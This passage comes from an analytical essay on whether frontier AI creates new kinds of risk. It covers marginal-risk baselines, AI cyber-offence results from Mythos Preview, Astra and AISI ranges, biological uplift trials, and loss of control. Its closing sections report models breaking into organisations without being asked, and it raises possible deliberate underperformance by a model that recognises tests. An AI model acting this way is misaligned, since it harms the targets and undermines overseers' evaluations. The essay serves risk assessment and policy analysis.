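The ratio of a risk to its baseline is defined only if the baseline is above zero. In the invented example, the ratio is 4 divided by 0.2, or 20. If nothing like the attack had been possible before, the baseline would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined. The difference would still be 4 minus 0, or 4, so when a risk did not exist before, the marginal risk equals the total risk.

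The lack of evidence is a harder problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baselines from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, but notes that loss of control has no baseline of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattack, from risks it creates, such as a rogue AI, and recommends using marginal risk mainly for the first kind.

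Kapoor and colleagues avoided the problem of finding a baseline by leaving out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend assessing marginal risk for a group of uncertain dangers that includes loss of control, but search engines provide no obvious baseline for loss of control.

Whether the baseline is zero can also depend on how broadly someone describes the event. A language model copying itself to another computer without permission had no precedent before language models existed. If the event is described as a program copying itself, it has many precedents, because computer worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, have done this since the 1980s. The broad description is useful for finding defences that already work against worms, but it becomes misleading if it hides a difference that would make those defences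 fail, such as a program's ability to devise a new way in when the old one is blocked.

### The uniqueness debate in computer ethics

Philosophers debated a similar question about computers long before generative AI. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers give people new capabilities, and therefore new choices, for which they often have no adequate rules. He called this lack of rules a policy vacuum. Before people can fill it, they sometimes have to decide what kind of thing they are making rules for. To settle who may own a computer program, for example, they have to decide whether a program is more like an idea, a text or a process.

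In *Computer Ethics* (1985), Deborah Johnson saw the difficult questions raised by computers as new versions of familiar moral problems. Reading someone's files without permission raises a question about privacy, as reading their letters does. On this view, people can keep their existing moral principles, although applying them may be difficult.

Walter Maner disagreed in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), arguing that some problems would not have arisen without computers and have no satisfactory analogy elsewhere. People usually deal with an unfamiliar case by comparing it with a familiar one, so if every comparison fails, they may have to find new principles. Suppose a bank programmer takes a fraction of a cent from each of millions of accounts. Johnson's approach would treat this as theft. Someone who shares Maner's view could reply that the case is puzzling because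 no victim loses anything noticeable, and that comparing it to ordinary theft leaves this out.

In *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002), Herman Tavani objected to inferring that a moral problem is unique because the technology involved is unique. A computer may have features that no earlier machine had, but the wrong that someone does with it may still be an old one. One of his cases was cyberstalking, in which the stalker uses the internet to find and follow a victim. Tavani also thought that the moral problems computers raise could deserve separate study even if none of them was unique.

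## Has AI made cyberattack a different kind of threat?

People broke into computers for decades before generative AI, and the theft, spying and sabotage that follow are familiar crimes. Those who argue that AI has changed the threat point to one part of the work that only a few experts could do. In 2026, models began to do that part themselves, at least in tests.

### Where attackers needed experts

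Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do something the program should forbid. Developers fix a vulnerability by issuing a patch. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the developers don't know about it and so haven't patched it. To find one, a person has to read unfamiliar code closely, guess which of its assumptions might fail and test the guess.

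After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a system. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so the attacker may have to combine several flaws. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to build. It may then give access to only one machine. An intruder who wants to control a company's whole network has to work through the rest of it, which takes patience and planning more than rare skill.

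Attacking a careless victim requires little of this expertise. A criminal with a stolen password, or a ready-made exploit for an old flaw the victim never patched, needs no original research. The shortage of experts therefore protected well-defended targets much more than poorly defended ones.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke HAWK, but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, nearly all without human steering, and these included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video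 software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model. At first outsiders could check little of this, because Anthropic withheld the details of most of the flaws. It explained in a technical post that more than 99% were still unpatched and that publishing the details would have been irresponsible.

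The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, soon measured the model independently using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. An attempt counts as a completion only if the model finishes every step, so the change from none to three in ten looks more abrupt than the underlying improvement.

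The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that an OpenAI model soon became the second to complete such a simulation. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the original's success rate and became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

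In May an Anthropic team published *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models exploit flaws separately from how well they find them. The team used ExploitBench, which outside researchers had built from 41 patched flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. The models received each flaw and had to write an exploit for it. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly turn them into attacks. It gained full control of the component in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so even once under the same conditions. In a second test, with 898 flaws, a two-hour limit and some protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

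### What smaller models could reproduce

Sceptics of Anthropic's announcement pointed to an experiment by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a security company. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap open models, which recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models he tried, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cited this experiment and a second study as signs that small models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had presented.

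But isolating the code had removed most of the search. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. By the commenter's count, the small models reported a flaw in all 18 trials where one was present, but also in 12 of the 18 where there was none. Suppose that one in 1,000 pieces of code contains a serious flaw. A model with that record would catch it, but would also raise

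999 × 12/18 = 666 false alarms

and somebody would have to check them all. Eighteen trials are too few to fix the rate precisely, but even a much lower one would swamp a small team. The experiment also tested mainly whether models could recognise and explain a flaw, whereas Cheng and colleagues found the largest gap in exploitation.

Fort's broader argument has more support. He thinks the advantage lies less in the model itself than in the harness, the system around the model into which security experts build their knowledge. (AISLE has a commercial interest in this view, as Anthropic has in the opposite one.) *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. So withholding the best model gives defenders less time than a ranking of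 models would suggest. Once an expert has built a good harness, people without that expertise can use it.

### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can attack many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

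By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence and stated that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorisation may explain much of the drop, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. During this second test Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Human experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

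An outside evaluation gave a more mixed result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems at odds with a rating that depends on hardened targets. Irregular may have used a stricter standard of "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have gotten better performance from the model.

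OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its cyber abilities restricted. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work at first, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. When people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of at least one success:

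1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Refusal is only one layer of protection, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's actions and stricter refusals for accounts that look risky, so someone who keeps trying may lose access.

OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Anthropic faced the same trade-off and in October introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Any head start the restrictions give defenders is likely to be short. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

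### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December AISI published the most demanding public test so far, a range called Zero Energy that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak route planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no planted route and stronger protection.

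| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result is therefore reliable for this network, but 12 attacks on one network are weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

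The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

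Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, when they should have had to break in first. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

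AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better scaffolding or human guidance could improve it. AISI also thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The setup error weakens the evidence that the models can get into a protected network from outside, but it has much less effect on the evidence that they can take over a well-protected network once inside.

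### Why the change might be one of kind

AISI gave the models a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its test networks before. Defenders can study an older hacking program and block what it does, but a model that does its own research can look for another way in when one is blocked.

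The price matters as much as the skill. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then on average

cost of one successful attack = c / p

If a team of specialists costs $20,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, each success costs an average of $80,000, so a thief has no reason to attack a firm that would yield $30,000. If an AI agent costs $168 per attempt, the average cost per success is $8,400 even if it succeeds against real defenders only one time in 50, and the same firm becomes a profitable target. Many organisations that were never worth an expert's time could therefore become worth attacking.

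But the $168 is the cost of running the model with its safeguards off, a version OpenAI doesn't sell to the public. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards, find someone reselling access illegally, or wait for an equally capable model with public weights.

### Why it might be an old threat made larger

The NCSC has repeatedly argued that the fundamentals have not changed. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported his view that the danger is that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals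 much. Installing updates, limiting access and keeping good records all still help against an AI attacker.

Even Mythos Preview mostly found familiar types of vulnerability. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but found that it had not discovered any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

Tests without defenders also don't measure how well a model can stay unnoticed, which attackers find difficult. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at this than at breaking in. Astra succeeded on 52% of the evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while the score on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. A company with an alert security team might therefore have stopped some of the intrusions that succeeded on Zero Energy.

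The NCSC sees a need to act even though the weaknesses are familiar. It titled its response to the AISI test *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its position is consistent, since the ability to exploit old weaknesses can change greatly.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find the same flaws. Unlike attackers, developers can search a program before releasing it and fix what they find. If they did this thoroughly, better models would eventually leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

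That benefit comes slowly, because most of the world's software is already in use. Fixing it takes several steps: someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing, and then every user has to install it. The patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Suppose that attackers need 20 days to turn a new patch into an exploit and a hospital needs 30 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for

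30 − 20 = 10 days

If a model cuts the time attackers need to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. To get back to ten days of exposure, it would have to install the patch within 11 days, and finding flaws faster would not help it do that. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could build exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched.

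Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes his argument that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital's agent that shuts down the wrong machine may interrupt treatment. Chismon also thinks that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

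### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each attack. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its results. The campaign was an early sign that agents could carry out much of a real attack, but the group was already skilled at spying, so the case doesn't show that AI had turned novices into experts.

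Data for 2026 show a surge in the number of software flaws found and fixed. Epoch AI reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. These figures don't show how quickly users install the patches.

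In September, and again in early November, officials had seen no increase in attacks comparable to the increase in patches. But on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with free software that security professionals had designed to test defences. The most prominent of these packages, Artex, reportedly played a part in a breach of the European Commission in October.

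Both findings may be right. AI-assisted attacks can become more common because there are more attackers or because existing attackers have switched to AI tools, and only a count of all attacks could distinguish the two. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* covers the start of 2026 but gives no figure for the same months of 2025, so it doesn't show a trend.

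According to the NCSC, the new attacks exploited only known weaknesses, the tools gave the attackers only what a typical attacker could already get, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. So far, criminals are using AI to attack neglected systems faster, and the NCSC has not described anything like the original research that AISI saw in its range.

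### Which senses of "new" fit

The capability is clearly new for machines, though skilled human teams have long been able to take over well-protected networks. No model had finished AISI's weakly defended cyber range before April 2026, but by December two models had taken over a much better protected one. There is also good evidence that attacks cost less with AI, at least when counting only the computing.

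It is less certain that the capability has reached people who lacked it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Until someone runs a randomised trial of how much they help novices, the claim that amateurs can now carry out expert attacks remains a reasonable inference from what the models do on their own. The attacks the NCSC has seen neither confirm nor refute it.

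Of the ways cyberattack could be a new kind of risk, the best supported is that an old safeguard has failed. Many organisations relied, often without realising it, on skilled attackers not having time to look at them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI-assisted attacker can now find in minutes. The harms are the same as before, and so are the methods in the attacks seen so far, though an attack that an agent starts by itself, as in the Hugging Face breach, would have a new cause.

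## Does AI help people make biological weapons they could not make before?

A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on a computer, but a person still has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory. Much of the research on AI and biological weapons has therefore examined how much more people achieve with a model's help than without it.

People who warn about AI and biological weapons may be making either of two claims. One is that AI lets novices reproduce weapons that experts already know how to make, which would add new actors to an existing danger. The other is that AI lets experts create a new kind of threat, for which there might be no vaccine or diagnostic test ready. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because AI that helps novices may not help experts.

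OpenAI's two biological thresholds draw roughly the same distinction. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the High threshold as a "novice pursuing a known pathogen" and the Critical threshold as an "expert pursuing a novel pathogen". In its framework, OpenAI expects High models to make terrorism with known threats more frequent, and fears that Critical models could lead to millions of deaths while society had few defences. The match is not perfect, because the Critical threshold also covers a model that needs no human help.

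### Trials on paper

Two organisations published trials in January 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model. RAND, an American research institute, asked about a dozen teams of roughly three people to play terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

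OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. If they were real, GPT-4 helped experts more than students, which does not fit the claim about novices.

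These trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect. They also tested only whether people could find information and write plans, not whether they could carry out those plans, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Models overtake virologists on a test

In 2025 models began to outscore specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements about it. Test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and according to METR (2026) it outperformed 94% of the experts.

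The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose that a question has six statements and that a person judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁶, so

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22

0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61

An expert who scores 22% may therefore judge 78% of the individual statements correctly, and a model that scores 61%, as the best models now do, may judge 92% correctly. The model is still clearly ahead, but its lead is smaller than in the headline scores.

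In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not shown that the model would help a novice make a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and a terminal. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help novices.

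### Into the laboratory

Only a trial with real equipment could show whether a model's knowledge helps people gain practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early trial of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a standard exercise with harmless bacteria, using either a reasoning model or only the internet. The pilot had ten participants and was useful mainly for learning how to run such a study.

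Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

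The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

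A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The interval in the top row is very wide because only nine people succeeded. The models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial produced fewer successes than its researchers and outside forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without models and 27% with them. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

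A standard formula shows how many people a more conclusive trial would need. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models, the number in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 320 people, four times as many as Active Site had.

Other results from the trial slightly favour the models. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The estimate of 1.42 in the table combines evidence from all five tasks, and the team estimates a probability of about 86% that the true effect is positive. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance. Still, a modest benefit from the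 models of mid-2025 seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely, at least for users like these.

### How a model can beat experts and barely help beginners

The benefit to novices is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet on tasks relevant to biosecurity, and sometimes outperformed experts. None of the tasks required laboratory work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming and agent tasks.

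A benchmark compares a model with an expert, but an uplift trial compares a novice who has a model with a novice who has a search engine. The second gap can be much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that novices with weeks to search find the right instructions 60% of the time, that a model raises this to 80%, and that one person in ten can carry the instructions out:

without a model: 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

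with a model: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

The model halves the number of people who end up with the wrong instructions, but the success rate rises by only two percentage points. A trial of 153 people would usually fail to detect an increase that small.

Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people normally gain from practice or from watching somebody else. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a careful movement or a healthy sample looks like. Participants who had models became less confident between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping.

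But part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect advice, which a novice would have had trouble noticing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so better models could help novices more than the trial suggests, even if they are no better at teaching manual skills.

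The trial also gives reason to doubt that inexperience is a strong barrier. More than half of the participants without models completed the cell-growing task, although the organisers had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security professionals may be relying too much on people's lack of them. If this is right, the danger from novices is greater than many people assumed, but some of it existed before AI, which leaves less for a model to add.

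Time and supplies limit people as well. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions, and some might have finished with more time. But Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and let participants do each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention and make all the steps work together. The trial did not measure whether models help with either.

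### The ratings of the latest models

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6 Astra rests mainly on four question-based tests of laboratory know-how. Astra exceeded the company's indicative threshold on three of them. It passed two outright, scoring 48% on one against a threshold of 36%. The third has 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra scored 63% on it, below the threshold of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. That figure is an upper limit on what the model knows. OpenAI also suspects that this test and one of the two Astra passed outright have become too easy to be informative. It calls the High rating a precaution and says further laboratory studies may change it.

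The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had similar biology abilities to its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November ratings of the model, which were Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives it a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points above the previous model. It improved on some other biology tests and did worse on others, and SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in its abilities.

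Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident in that judgment, partly because the model could be underperforming on purpose. The biology scores contain no direct evidence of this, but the concern is reasonable because the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

### Help for experts

There is less evidence about whether AI helps experts. Most of it comes from tests of what a model can do alone, not what a trained biologist could do with it. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of help to experts to begin now, but warns that such trials will be much harder to design. Researchers can't, for example, ask virologists to invent a new threat and then see whether it works.

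OpenAI instead tests whether its models can predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four tests. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect the protein's function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, so scoring below them does not show that the model is safely short of being dangerous.

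OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see what threats GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is mildly reassuring about the model's own creativity. However, OpenAI had told the experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge would when looking for ideas. An expert who already has an idea and wants help developing it would use the model quite differently.

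Some scientists appear to use chatbots for risky work. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such research often has legitimate purposes too, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, or that Claude's help made a difference. But they show why a company that watches only for novices could miss risky work by scientists.

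The other part of the Critical definition covers a model that works without people. The firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a several-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run by itself, with harmless organisms and in simulation. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have.

### What biological design tools add

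Chatbots learn mainly from text, whereas biological design tools are specialised models that learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences. They predict what a molecule will do or generate new ones, and scientists use them to develop medicines. These tools matter mostly for the claim about experts, who might use them to explore designs not found in nature. A beginner would struggle to choose a sensible goal for such a tool or to judge its output.

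The best-known warning comes from chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes a drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours after its users reversed its objective. According to the same article, many scientists think current protections are sufficient. Each predicted molecule still needs laboratory testing, so a list of them is far from being a weapon. Biology is harder still, because the behaviour of a living thing depends on far more than one molecule. A result on a computer can also be new without anyone knowing what it does, as with the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in DNA databases.

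General-purpose agents may soon make these tools available to more people. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological safeguards removed, to rebuild published design tools from the papers that describe them. Its versions achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance. Withholding a tool while publishing its method may therefore offer less protection than before. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the results of OpenAI's life sciences model on the design tests and a trust-based access scheme.

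### Whether safeguards should follow the tests or the trials

A developer that based its safeguards on test scores would have had them in place since 2025, while one that relied on laboratory trials could argue that nobody has yet shown a need for them.

The argument for waiting for trials is that they measure what novices achieve with a model rather than what the model knows. Hong and colleagues found a clear gap between the two, and a company that relies on question tests alone will tend to overestimate the danger. Safeguards also block some harmless work. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so legitimate researchers met roughly five times as many refusals. The share of hazardous requests refused rose from 66% to 83%. OpenAI reduces the burden on legitimate research by giving approved life-science organisations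 wider access.

The main argument for acting on test scores is that trials take time. Participants in Active Site's trial used models from the summer of 2025, and newer models were already in use when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. GovAI argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and that researchers should ideally run new trials every six months to check the benchmarks.

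The case for acting early is stronger, at least for filters and monitoring, which a company can relax later. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 cannot justify removing a safeguard against mass deaths. The trials are still relevant to how strict the safeguards should be, and they are evidence against the claim that chatbots have already turned beginners into competent virologists.

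## Is a system that acts outside its instructions a new class of risk?

In cyberattacks and bioterrorism, a person intends the harm and a model helps. But in several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, models broke into real organisations without being asked. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between the damage a malicious user could do by directing a model with strong cyber skills and the damage the model could do by taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users want.

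Misaligned action is the strongest candidate for a new class of risk because its harm has a different cause and needs different remedies. Companies limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and banning suspicious users. Neither helps when a system carries out an innocent request in a harmful way. Keeping a model from the public is not enough either, since the harm can begin while the company is still training or testing it.

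### What loss of control would require

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's authority and people cannot readily stop or correct it. It requires three things at once:

- **Ability:** the system can get around restrictions and keep going when people try to stop it.
- **Tendency:** it does so without anyone asking.
- **Opportunity:** it has access to networks, accounts or tools, and too little supervision.

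A model poses this risk only if it can escape and tries to, so evidence of just one of these is not evidence of the whole risk. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes the report as calling the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Most of the incidents below happened after that report.

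### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a closed environment with no direct internet access and with some safeguards switched off. Most of the problems came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

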